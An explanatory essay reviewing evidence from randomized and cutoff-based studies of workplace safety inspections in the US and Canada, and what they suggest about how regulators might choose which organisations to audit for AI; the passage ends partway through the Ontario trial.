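# What randomized workplace safety inspections teach about choosing whom to audit in AI

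## Workplace inspections, AI audits and the problem of choosing whom to examine

In a workplace safety inspection, a government officer visits a workplace, checks it against safety rules and can order repairs or propose fines. In an AI audit, outsiders examine an organisation's AI systems and practices against a law, a standard or the organisation's own claims. On a large scale, both have more sites than people to examine them, so someone has to decide whom to visit and how often. Safety agencies have been making that decision for half a century, and some have used a lottery for part of it. A lottery lets researchers measure the effect of a visit, much as a drug trial measures the effect of a pill. AI audits are too new to have a record of that kind, so it makes sense to look closely at workplace inspections first.

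In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces under a 1970 law, alongside state agencies in the states that run their own programmes. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists about 1,850 federal and state inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or roughly one inspector for every 70,000 workers. The number is probably lower now, because OSHA lost more than 180 federal inspectors in the year to September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). OSHA's head wants to start filling 180 vacancies.

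With that staff, OSHA and the states inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). According to *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, federal OSHA had enough officers in 2023 to inspect each workplace in its jurisdiction once every 186 years. That is an average, and no agency works through its workplaces in turn. A plant with a bad record may be inspected several times in a decade. Many small firms will never be inspected, partly because Congress attaches a clause to OSHA's annual budget that bars most inspections of small employers in low-risk industries.

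### What happens in an inspection

Take a factory that stamps car parts out of sheet metal. The officer normally arrives without warning. The federal rule, OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, allows notice in only four situations:

- when danger is imminent and the employer can start removing it at once;
- when the visit has to happen after hours or needs special preparation;
- when the right people might otherwise be absent;
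- when the local director thinks notice would make the inspection more thorough.

Even then, the employer usually gets no more than 24 hours' notice. Anyone who warns an employer of an inspection without authority risks a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both.

Before the visit, the officer looks up the factory's inspection history and the standards most likely to apply to metal presses. On arrival, the officer shows credentials, and the employer may insist on a warrant before letting anyone in. At an opening conference, the officer explains why OSHA picked this workplace and how much of it the visit will cover. A manager then accompanies the officer on a walk-through, and a workers' representative may join them. The officer looks for hazards, reads the factory's injury records and talks to some employees in private. If a press has no guard over its moving parts, the officer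 may point this out and the factory may fix it on the spot. The law still requires a citation, though a prompt repair counts in the employer's favour. The visit ends with a closing conference about the findings and the employer's options.

The citation, a written notice of the rules that the factory allegedly broke, may arrive much later, since OSHA has six months from the violation to issue it. The citation sets a deadline for each repair and lists any proposed fine. According to OSHA's guidance, the employer can either make the repairs by the deadline and pay, or contest the citation, the fine or the repair date within 15 working days. The state programmes work in much the same way. The Virginia Department of Labor and Industry (2026), for example, gives employers 15 working days to pay and repair, ask for an informal conference, or contest in writing. In the federal system, a contested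 case goes to an independent review commission. If the employer neither contests nor settles, the citation becomes a final order.

In fiscal 2015, 65 percent of federal inspections that produced a citation ended in an informal or expedited settlement, and the informal settlements cut the fine by about 41 percent on average, according to *We are a small agency with a very large mission* in the trade magazine ISHN. Those figures are old, but they are a reason not to assume that employers pay the full fine an officer proposes.

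### Planned and triggered visits

OSHA inspects some workplaces in response to an event, such as a worker's complaint, a fatal machine accident or a tip from another agency. It calls these inspections "unprogrammed", though "triggered" is plainer. It plans other inspections, which it calls "programmed", under programmes that send officers to industries and operations with known hazards such as heat, silica dust or falls.

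Federal OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections in fiscal 2025. Of these, 13,962 (46 percent) were planned and 16,311 were triggered: 6,664 by complaints, 6,079 by referrals, 909 by deaths or catastrophes, and 2,659 by other events. Many complaints don't lead to an inspection. OSHA may instead telephone the employer about a less serious complaint, and it generally doesn't send an officer if the employer's written reply satisfies the person who complained.

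Planned visits also have low priority. OSHA ranks imminent danger first, then severe injuries, complaints and referrals, and finally targeted inspections. A shortage of inspectors should therefore reduce planned visits most, and the counts are consistent with this. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the federal total fell by 4,352 inspections, and planned visits accounted for 3,208 of the drop, nearly three quarters.

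An agency can freely choose where to inspect only when it plans visits. No agency would decide by lottery whether to investigate a death, so evidence from randomized inspections covers only planned visits and doesn't show how much good an agency does by answering complaints.

To plan visits, an agency also needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the organisations it will choose from. These lists are often less complete than they look. The Labor Department's inspector general found that between 2016 and 2020 an average of 59 percent of establishments failed to file their required yearly injury reports, and that OSHA could not tell whether a given establishment had to file (*Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2026). If an agency builds its list of dangerous workplaces from those reports, it will miss a factory that files nothing,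 even if many workers there are injured.

### Why inspected and uninspected workplaces make a bad comparison

Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones is an unreliable way to find out whether inspections work, because agencies choose which workplaces to inspect. OSHA, like many regulators, tends to send inspectors where past injury rates were high, as Johnson and colleagues note, so the two groups differed before any inspection took place.

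An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the stamping factory had 8 serious injuries per 100 workers last year, where "serious" means that the worker missed at least one day of work. Last year was partly bad luck, and the rate would have fallen to 6.5 this year without an inspection. OSHA inspects the factory and the rate falls to 6, so the inspection prevented half an injury per 100 workers. Comparing the factory with uninspected ones, whose rate is 3, would make inspections seem to double injuries, while comparing it with its own previous year would make them seem to prevent a quarter of injuries. The second error comes from ignoring regression to the mean: a group picked for an unusually bad year will on average do better the next year, even without an inspection.

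The first error can be written out exactly. Let Y₁ be the injury rate that a site would have with an inspection and Y₀ the rate that it would have without one. No one ever observes both for the same site in the same year. The gap between inspected and uninspected sites breaks into two parts:

observed gap = (average of Y₁ − Y₀ among inspected sites) + (average Y₀ of inspected sites − average Y₀ of uninspected sites)

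The first part is the effect of the inspection, −0.5 in the example. The second is selection bias, the difference that would have existed without inspections, which is 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. Together they give the misleading +3. Researchers can reduce the selection bias by comparing factories of the same size, industry and injury history. They cannot adjust for factors that were not recorded, such as an officer's hunch about a careless manager.

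A lottery removes the problem. Suppose a local office has a list of 200 high-injury factories and time to inspect 100. If it draws the 100 at random, the two halves will on average have the same past injuries, share of careless managers and bad luck. The selection term is then zero apart from chance differences, which shrink as the number of factories grows. OSHA did roughly this from 1999 to 2014 under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which listed high-injury workplaces and chose among them by lot when an office could not visit them all. Research using lotteries, first in California and later across 28 states, found that inspections cut injuries by about 9 percent. Strictly, such a result holds only for the workplaces on the list, so a result from high-injury factories is little guide to what an inspector would achieve at an insurance office.

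In practice, officers miss some of the sites drawn in a lottery and visit some undrawn ones after a complaint. Researchers therefore report two numbers. The assignment effect, which statisticians call "intention-to-treat", is the average difference between drawn and undrawn sites, whether or not officers visited them. The per-inspection effect estimates the effect of a visit where one took place. Researchers calculate it by dividing the assignment effect by the difference that the draw made to the chance of a visit. If officers reach 80 percent of drawn factories and 10 percent of undrawn ones, the draw raised that chance by 70 percentage points. An assignment effect of −0.35 injuries per 100 workers then implies a per-inspection effect of −0.35 / 0.70 = −0.5.

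The division is valid only if the draw affects injuries solely by changing who gets a visit. This condition would fail if a factory heard it was on this year's list and fitted machine guards before anyone came.

### The factory, its sister plant and its competitor

An inspection of the stamping factory can also change workplaces that no inspector has visited, such as a plant the same firm owns in another state or a competitor across town that makes the same parts.

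Specific deterrence is a change an organisation makes because it was itself inspected or penalised. An example is the factory fitting guards to its presses because an officer came or because it was fined. General deterrence is a change at organisations that inspectors did not visit, made because inspections and penalties exist or become known. Part of it is the threat effect, which comes from an organisation's own chance of being inspected. The competitor may fit guards because it also has a high injury rate and expects to be inspected next, even if it has never heard of the factory's inspection.

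Spillover is the effect of one organisation's inspection on another. For example, the firm's safety manager might forward the citation to a sister plant, which then fits guards as well. Spillover can overlap with general deterrence, as when a competitor reads about the fine in the local paper and is frightened. It can also involve little fear, as when a sister plant copies a good design for a guard.

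These distinctions affect what a lottery can measure. Before the draw, every factory on the list faces the same chance of a visit, so any improvement caused by that threat occurs in both groups and cancels out when researchers compare them. If the sister plant is among the undrawn sites and improves because of the factory's inspection, the gap narrows and the study understates the effect of inspections. The study can also overstate the effect if undrawn factories learn that they won't be inspected that year and relax. A lottery among sites is therefore good at isolating specific deterrence but poor at measuring the other effects, and an agency that cares about all injuries needs to measure those too.

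### AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of how a system performs with how it is supposed to perform. It distinguishes audits by who carries them out: the company itself (first-party), a customer or someone the customer hires (second-party), or a nominally independent body (third-party). Choosing whom to audit becomes a public question mainly with third-party audits, when a regulator or an auditor acting under its rules has to pick targets. Across the industries the paper examines, public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, because regulators lack the capacity to examine everyone. For the most capable AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information.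 They would combine periodic assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring. The first two correspond closely to planned and triggered workplace inspections, but the monitoring has no real counterpart in a safety officer's visit.

How a regulator should choose whom to audit depends heavily on whether it is auditing developers or deployers. A developer trains or substantially modifies AI models; a deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as an employer does when it screens job applicants with one. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier" systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and only a handful of firms build them. A regulator could audit all of those firms, so the hard choices are when to audit and which systems and practices to examine. Auditing a random subset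 would teach it little, because with so few firms, chance differences between the audited and unaudited ones could hide any effect of the audit. Deployers are far more numerous and much more like OSHA's 8 million worksites, in that most will go unexamined in any year and the regulator has to choose among them. It also has to find them, which can be harder than finding a factory because an employer's use of screening software may be invisible from outside, even to the applicants it rejects.

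## What randomly assigned inspections did to injuries

### California's random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those firms with 409 similar firms that Cal/OSHA had not picked. Relative to the comparison firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

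Only the inspected half of the sample came from a random draw. The U.S. Department of Labor points out in a review of the study that Levine and colleagues knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn, but not which firms had been in the draw and missed out, so they could not use the latter as a comparison group. Instead, they matched each inspected firm with another single-site firm in the same industry and region of California that had at least 10 employees and no inspection in the previous two years. If several firms qualified, they took the one closest in size. Some of the matches may have been firms that Cal/OSHA drew but never visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The department classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence as moderate.

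That rating seems fair, though the design is much better than an ordinary comparison. Cal/OSHA did not choose these firms because of a recent accident, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The researchers also used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in injuries at the comparison firms from the change at the inspected firms over the same years. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between the groups. Injuries had followed similar paths in both groups before the inspections. The remaining risk is that something else changed in only one group at about the time of the inspections.

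The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 16 percent for the decline in injuries and from 8 to 40 percent for the decline in costs, after converting the abstract's figures from what appear to be logarithmic units. Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied. The team counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

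The study also tested the complaint that inspections destroy jobs. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6 percent of the comparison firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment at inspected firms was 2.7 percent higher than expected from the comparison firms, with an interval from −0.5 to +5.8 percent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker. The estimate was +0.2 percent, but the interval runs from −8.4 to +8.8 percent, so a loss large enough for an owner to notice is possible.

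Levine also estimated the savings in dollars. The firms' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26 percent cut saves about $6,600 a year, or $33,000 over five years. Levine's headline figure for employers and their insurers is higher, $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, because it adds $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production, for every dollar of compensation. That multiplier comes from an insurer's survey of business executives, so the $33,000 is better supported, although both figures depend on the imprecise 26 percent estimate.

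### How the federal lottery worked

For their next study, the same researchers had the list that they lacked in California. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the target lists from OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme (SST), on which both the drawn and the undrawn workplaces appear. The paper's online appendix sets out how a workplace came to be drawn:

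1. **Survey.** Each year OSHA asked 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries how many injuries they had recorded in the previous calendar year. For most of the period, the survey covered only workplaces with at least 40 employees.
2. **Lists.** The next year, OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list.
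3. **Capacity.** OSHA told each of its 81 area offices which primary-list workplaces were in its territory. An office that could not visit them all entered into OSHA's software the number it expected to manage.
4. **Draw.** The software picked that many workplaces at random. If the office finished early, it entered another number and the software drew again from those left. An office turned to its secondary list, using the same procedure, only after it had at least attempted every inspection on the primary list.

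OSHA used two injury rates to make the lists. One counts only serious injuries. The other, called the DART rate, also counts injuries that lead to restricted duties or a transfer to another job. In 2008, a workplace went on the primary list if it had at least 9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers or a DART rate of at least 11. The stamping factory, with 8 serious injuries per 100 workers, would have been on the secondary list unless its DART rate reached 11. The average DART rate was 12.8 on the primary lists and 7.0 on the secondary lists, compared with 2.3 across the private sector.

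The lottery produces a usable comparison only where an office ran out of time partway through a list. If an office visited every workplace on its primary list, that list had no undrawn workplaces to compare them with. The lists for 2001 to 2010 held about 92,000 listings (one workplace on one year's list) in the states that federal OSHA regulates directly. The researchers excluded lists that offices had finished, along with workplaces that had been inspected recently, had closed, or were listed only because OSHA doubted their injury reports. This left 16,141 listings, of which the software had drawn 6,977 and passed over 9,164.

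The SST procedure also gave workplaces little chance to react to being drawn. Such a reaction would have made the estimated effect per inspection invalid. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the target list until an inspector arrived unannounced. It did send letters warning employers about their high injury rates, but it sent them to drawn and undrawn workplaces alike.

### Why one trial gives 3, 4 and 9 percent

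In the published paper, Johnson and colleagues report that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction. Other accounts of the same trial give 3 or 4 percent. These figures measure different things and don't conflict.

Johnson and colleagues report in the appendix that workplaces not randomly assigned to inspection averaged 4.62 serious injuries a year over the year of the inspection list and the next four years. Those assigned to inspection averaged 0.178 fewer, a 3.8 percent reduction. The paper's main statistical model, which is better suited to counts of rare events, estimates a 3.4 percent reduction. Judging by its standard error, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 6.6 percent, barely excluding zero.

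Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, summarises an earlier analysis that followed a plan the researchers had published in advance. In that analysis, serious injuries fell by 3 percent among workplaces randomly selected for inspection, over the year of the inspection and the next three years. About 80 percent of those workplaces received an inspection, so the estimated reduction per inspection was roughly 4 percent (3 / 0.80), or 0.8 fewer injuries. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

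The 4 percent figure is conservative, because it treats the undrawn workplaces as if OSHA had never inspected them. In fact OSHA inspected 24 percent of them within the next three years, often because they came up in a later draw. If those visits also prevented injuries, they narrowed the gap between the groups. The adjustment is awkward because the visits came later, so any benefit from them came later too. Johnson and colleagues' appendix shows how the two groups converged:

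| End of calendar year | Drawn workplaces inspected under SST | Undrawn workplaces inspected under SST | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the list | 18% | 0% | 18 points |
| 1 year later | 73% | 6% | 67 points |
| 2 years later | 76% | 17% | 59 points |
| 3 years later | 78% | 24% | 54 points |
| 4 years later | 78% | 28% | 50 points |

Dividing the assignment effect by the final gap gives 3.4 / 0.50 = 6.8 percent or 3.8 / 0.50 = 7.6 percent, depending on the model. For injuries, the same division gives 5 × 0.178 / 0.50, or about 1.8 per inspection over five years. This accounts for most of the difference between 4 and 9 percent, but the results are still below 9 percent and 2.4 injuries.

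Timing could account for much of the rest. OSHA issued its lists between April and August and inspected most of the selected workplaces in the following calendar year. An inspection in October can prevent few of that year's injuries. If inspections affect injuries only from the next calendar year, the relevant gap is zero in the year of the list, then 18, 67, 59 and 54 points, an average of about 40. Dividing by that average gives 8.6 to 9.6 percent, or about 2.2 injuries. The published 9 percent is therefore plausible, though the paper's own method may differ from this calculation.

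This scaling doesn't make the evidence stronger. If the assignment effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 6.6 percent, dividing by 0.5 gives a per-inspection effect between 0.4 and 13 percent, and dividing by 0.4 gives one between 0.5 and 17 percent.

The result is close to the borderline, so how much to trust it depends partly on how freely the researchers could choose their analysis. They restricted their choices more than most researchers do. Before looking at the real results, they hid which workplaces OSHA had drawn and assigned fake inspections at random 500 times. They then chose the statistical model that most reliably found no effect from the fake inspections, and posted their plan publicly in July 2015. That plan followed workplaces for three years after the year of the list, the same period as in the Arnold Ventures summary. In January 2016 they posted an updated plan that extended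 this to four years, because they had learned that fewer undrawn workplaces than expected went on to get inspections. That is a sensible reason, but the p-value is 0.07 in the earlier analysis and about 0.04 in the later one, and readers shouldn't make much of the fact that only the later one falls below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Missing data seem to be a smaller problem. About 15 percent of the listings have no injury data for any year from the draw onwards, partly because some workplaces closed and the survey ended in 2011. Drawn and undrawn workplaces lacked data at almost exactly the same rate, so the gaps probably did not bias the comparison. Excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor record-keeping raised the assignment effect slightly, to about 4 percent.

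Arnold Ventures reports that the trial also found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival. Johnson and colleagues left those results out of their published paper, so the California study is the more detailed source on jobs.

### Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff

Researchers can also use the SST lists without relying on the lottery, by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list, a method called regression discontinuity. In the 2008 round, a factory with a DART rate of 11.1 made the list, while one with a rate of 10.9 made it only if its rate of serious injuries was high enough. The two were probably about equally dangerous, but the first was much more likely to be inspected.

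Using this method, Johnson and colleagues found that crossing the primary cutoff raised the chance of an SST inspection that year or the next by 31 percentage points. Serious injuries in the year after the list were 7 percent lower just above the cutoff than just below it (p = 0.08). The result at the secondary cutoff was similar, and combining the two gave a 7 percent reduction (p = 0.02).

Dividing the combined estimate by the 31-point jump gives an effect of about 22 percent per inspection, more than twice the lottery estimate of 9 percent. The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference: the cutoff estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, which may respond differently, and it covers only one year, when an inspection's effect may be strongest. The difference could also be due to chance, since the interval around the combined estimate, scaled the same way, runs from very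 roughly 4 to 40 percent, which includes the lottery estimate. The researchers separately tested the calculation's assumption that the threat of an inspection did not itself change injuries at the cutoff.

Li and Singleton found a similar figure for a different measure in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, a 2017 working paper published in the *ILR Review* in 2019. They matched about 155,000 pairs of injury surveys taken four years apart and looked at the primary cutoff. An inspection lowered the DART rate in the following calendar year by 1.8 per 100 workers, or about 20 percent. The result was statistically significant but imprecise. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 when they varied the width of the band around the cutoff and the method of fitting the curve.

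There are three reasons to treat the 20 percent with caution:

- **Missed matches.** The researchers had to link surveys to inspection records by name and address, and they estimate that they found about 83 percent of the inspections. Missing some makes the jump in inspections look too small and the effect of each one too big. Correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a sixth.
- **Other injury measures.** They found no significant effect on serious injuries alone, which is the outcome that fell in the lottery study, or on all recorded injuries together. They suggest that inspections may have turned some injuries that would have meant restricted duties into ones that needed only medical treatment. The estimates are too noisy to confirm that.
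- **Later years.** One and two years further on, the estimated effect was small and in the wrong direction. The benefit may have faded quickly, though again the uncertainty is large.

At the cutoff for the secondary list, Li and Singleton found no measurable change in injuries, whereas Johnson and colleagues found a drop of about 8 percent (p = 0.09). The results probably differ because many area offices never started their secondary list. Li and Singleton included those offices, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by less than 4 percentage points in their data, which is too little to reveal much about what inspections do. Johnson and colleagues kept only offices that had started the list, where crossing the cutoff raised the chance by 30 points.

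### A second federal trial that lost its data

OSHA also took part in a trial designed as an experiment, which Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) assessed for the Labor Department in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*. Starting in 2011, the trial assigned 840 high-injury workplaces to receive a warning letter and an inspection, and compared them with 425 control workplaces. The DART rate, which counts injuries and illnesses that lead to days away from work, restricted duty or job transfer, was 7.4 percent lower in the inspected group, but the confidence interval runs from a 24.7 percent fall to a 9.9 percent rise. A separate part of the trial tested the letter alone and found a difference of less than 1 percent, with a similarly wide interval.

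This is not evidence against the 9 percent figure, because Peto and colleagues calculate that the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 21 percent or more. The designers had planned to measure injuries with OSHA's annual survey, but OSHA cancelled it, so they had to rely on records that inspectors collected on follow-up visits. OSHA then failed to schedule those visits for about half of the control group. Injury data were missing for 71 percent of the control workplaces and 47 percent of the inspected ones. Peto and colleagues reweighted the remaining workplaces to compensate, which works only if the missing ones did not differ in unrecorded ways.

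Peto and colleagues also ran a cutoff study, using one year of OSHA's survey, and found no significant effect. Li and Singleton found none either when they restricted their data to that year, and found an effect only after pooling a decade of surveys. OSHA learned very little from a proper random draw among more than 1,200 workplaces because nobody had secured the outcome data, and a regulator planning a lottery for AI audits could make the same mistake.

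### How firm the average effect is, and where it applies

Inspecting a high-injury workplace probably reduces injuries, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. Nine percent is a reasonable central estimate, though half that or 15 percent would not be surprising.

The agreement between California's 9.4 percent and the federal 9 percent is encouraging, since the two studies cover different agencies, firms and injury records. But it is partly luck, because both intervals are wide. The California figure also counts all injury claims, whereas the federal one counts only serious injuries. The cutoff studies add less evidence than one would expect from their number, because they draw on the same federal programme and largely the same surveys as the lottery study.

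How long the effect lasts is also unsettled. The California team found that it persisted for five years. The federal lottery result is an average over five years, so it could reflect a steady benefit or a large one that fades. Li and Singleton's estimates weakly suggest that the effect fades.

Even at the low estimates, the benefit of an inspection would exceed its cost to OSHA. Johnson and colleagues put the cost to society of one serious injury at about $53,500 in 2018 dollars, and Arnold Ventures puts OSHA's cost for an SST inspection at about $3,400. Preventing 2.4 injuries is worth about $128,000, and preventing 0.8 about $43,000. This comparison leaves out what employers spend on repairs and new equipment, which Li and Singleton warn may be substantial.

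The results apply to a narrow part of the economy. In the federal lottery, 57 percent of the listings were in manufacturing, 14 percent in transport and warehousing, 11 percent in wholesale trade and 10 percent in nursing homes. Nearly all the workplaces had at least 40 employees, and none had received a full safety inspection in the previous two years. The trial therefore measures the effect of inspecting a dangerous workplace that has not had a full inspection recently, and a third inspection in three years might achieve less. The California firms were smaller, with 34 employees on average, but were also in high-hazard industries.

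Johnson and colleagues checked whether their results might extend to listed workplaces outside the lottery. A model built on half of the lottery sample predicted injuries about as well at those workplaces as in the other half of the sample. This suggests that the workplaces are similar, but it can't show that inspections would have the same effect outside the lottery. There is even less evidence about workplaces that weren't listed. Construction, for example, supplied only 4 of the 16,141 listings.

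## Why some inspections change behaviour and others do not

An average reduction in injuries of about 9 percent could mean that nearly every inspected workplace improves a little, or that some improve a lot and the rest don't change. To decide which visits are worth making, an agency needs to know how a visit prevents injuries. The three plausible routes are penalties, information and managers' attention.

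Penalties are the most obvious way for an inspection to change behaviour. An officer fines a stamping factory for an unguarded press, and the factory fits a guard because ignoring the citation would cost more. It may also check its other machines to avoid a second fine. If inspections work mainly through penalties, injuries should fall only where officers impose them, and only for the kinds of injury that safety rules cover. Larger fines should reduce injuries more.

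A visit can also tell the factory's managers something they may not have known, such as that the press was dangerous or that a suitable guard was cheap. In that case, a visit should help even without a fine, as long as the officer finds something. An adviser with no power to punish should do about as well. Most of the improvement should be in the hazards that the visitor pointed out.

A third possibility is that inspections work by drawing managers' attention to safety. Managers also have orders to fill and staff to hire, and they tend to deal with whatever seems most urgent. An inspection that reveals serious problems may make safety their priority for a while. If so, injuries of all kinds should fall, including those that no rule covers. A fine could still matter, but more because it gets managers' attention than because of the money.

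### Injuries that no rule covers

Strains from lifting, bending and repetitive movement make up nearly half of the serious injuries in American manufacturing. OSHA has no standard for them, so they are a good test of whether inspections prevent injuries that the rules don't address. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, studied manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers between 1992 and 1998. After an inspection with a penalty, these injuries fell by about 10 percent over four years. Injuries from getting caught in machinery or between objects, many of which OSHA's machine-guarding rules address directly, fell by about 3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

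Rule-related injuries as a group were down about 7 percent after inspections, and other injuries were down about 11 percent. The fall in other injuries is hard to explain if firms only repair what officers cite. But the difference between the two figures could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that inspections work better on injuries outside the rules. A Pennsylvania study, *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010), also found that inspections with penalties reduced both kinds of injury.

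The type of violation cited also seems to matter. When officers cited a plant under the general rule on protective equipment such as goggles and gloves, eye abrasions fell by about 24 percent over four years. Exertion injuries such as back strain, which goggles do not prevent, fell by nearly 30 percent, although that estimate is less certain. Citations for missing machine guards had no detectable effect on the injuries that guards prevent.

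The size of the fine does not explain this pattern. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) lists average fines of about $80 per worker for failing to provide protective equipment and $2,700 for violations involving machine guards and training. The comparison is rough, since Watson's inspections come from later years and more industries, but the citation with the clearest effect on injuries appears to carry a small fine.

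Mendeloff and Gray could count only injuries that kept someone off work, which may exaggerate the exertion result. An employer can keep a strained back out of that count by giving the worker light duties. This may have become common, since exertion injuries with days off work fell by 34 percent between 1992 and 1998 while crushing injuries rose by 3 percent. If plants did this more often after a fine, some of the 10 percent drop came from relabelling injuries, not preventing them. Mendeloff and Gray found only weak signs of this but could not rule it out.

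### Visits with and without a penalty

The best-known evidence for penalties comes from *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012), which linked workers' compensation claims to inspection records for single-site manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year in the following two years. The study found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

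The size limits have several possible explanations. A firm with 15 workers has so few injuries that a real improvement may not show up, and a large firm may have its own safety staff who already know what an inspector would say. The pattern is also not universal. Michaels (2012), the head of OSHA at the time, wrote in the commentary *OSHA does not kill jobs; It helps prevent jobs from killing workers* that small and large employers both benefited from California's random inspections.

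The effect of inspections can also change over time, so 19 to 24 percent should not be treated as a constant. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Gray and Mendeloff (2002) estimated that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by about 15 percent in 1979–85, 8 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline but could not settle on one.

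Washington State, which runs its own inspections, publishes more recent figures. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *DOSH Inspection and Citation Effect, 2018–2022* (2025), claims at inspected fixed sites, such as factories and schools, fell by "20.6%" more than at comparable uninspected sites. This is a gap in percentage points, between a fall of 21.8 percent and one of 1.2 percent. The technical report behind it, Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, gives a breakdown. It also covers consultations, which are voluntary advisory visits that employers usually request. These are the five-year average changes in claim rates at fixed sites, from the year of the visit to the next year:

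| Type of visit | All claims | Claims other than musculoskeletal disorders |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | +1.0% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −20.8% |
| Inspection with a citation | −24.7% | −26.5% |
| Inspection without a citation | −15.5% | −10.4% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | −10.7% |

Washington has no specific rule on musculoskeletal disorders, which include most strains. When those claims were excluded, the fall in claims after inspections with citations was slightly larger, while the fall after uncited inspections and consultations was smaller. So a citation may improve compliance with the rules, on top of a more general improvement that other visits also bring about. That would fit a mixture of all three routes. Unlike in Pennsylvania, claims fell much faster at uncited sites than at unvisited ones.

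These figures probably overstate the effect of a visit. In the latest year, 68 percent of the inspections were triggered, many by complaints or by injuries that put someone in hospital. Where an injury prompted the visit, part of the later fall is probably regression to the mean. Foley adjusts for firm size and for claims in the two years before the visit year, but not for unusually high claims in the visit year itself. Regression to the mean can't be the whole explanation, because planned inspections were followed by a similar fall (22.7 percent), although the state also chooses some of those sites for their claims records. Consultations have a different problem, since an employer who asks for advice is already interested in safety.

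The results also vary considerably. At sites that move, such as construction projects, claims fell 6.8 percent after inspections, compared with 3.1 percent without a visit, and rose 13.8 percent after consultations. *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections* (Institute for Work & Health, 2012) reports that an earlier Washington study, which pooled data from 1999 to 2008, found a gap of only 4.3 percent at fixed sites.

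### Why a fine is never assigned by lot

Officers can choose which factories to visit by lottery, but they issue fines based on what they find there. Suppose they inspect 100 randomly chosen factories. Sixty have a serious hazard, and repairing it prevents two injuries a year at each. The other 40 have little wrong. If officers fine all 60, injuries will fall at the fined factories and stay the same at the others, so the fines will appear to have caused the drop. Injuries would fall just as much with one-dollar fines, as long as the factories made the repairs.

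The Pennsylvania result is weaker because inspectors often found little to repair on visits that led to no penalty, and all three routes predict that such visits will achieve little. Mendeloff and Gray report that, in their similar data, penalties coincided so closely with citations for serious violations that using either measure gave much the same result. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of a fine from the effect of finding a serious hazard and ordering its repair.

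Fines may also look more effective than they are because some fined factories had a temporary lapse and would have recovered without a visit, or less effective because others have managers who resist any change. None of these studies varied fines at random among workplaces with the same violations, which an agency would have to do to isolate the effect of the fine itself.

### Consultation and inspection in Ontario

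*A randomised controlled study to evaluate the effectiveness of targeted occupational health* (Hogg-Johnson, Robson and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial in Ontario that compared inspection with advice among 2,153 manufacturing firms with poor claims records. The trial excluded the worst 2 percent, which the province had marked for four inspections a year. In 2006, the trial randomly assigned 600 firms to consultation by a health and safety association, 619 to inspection by the Ministry of Labour, and 934 to a control group that got the usual services.

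Over the next 21 months, claims fell by about 10 to 12 percent in all three groups. Assignment to either kind of visit had no detectable benefit. Without a control group, the province could easily have credited its programme with a 10 percent reduction.

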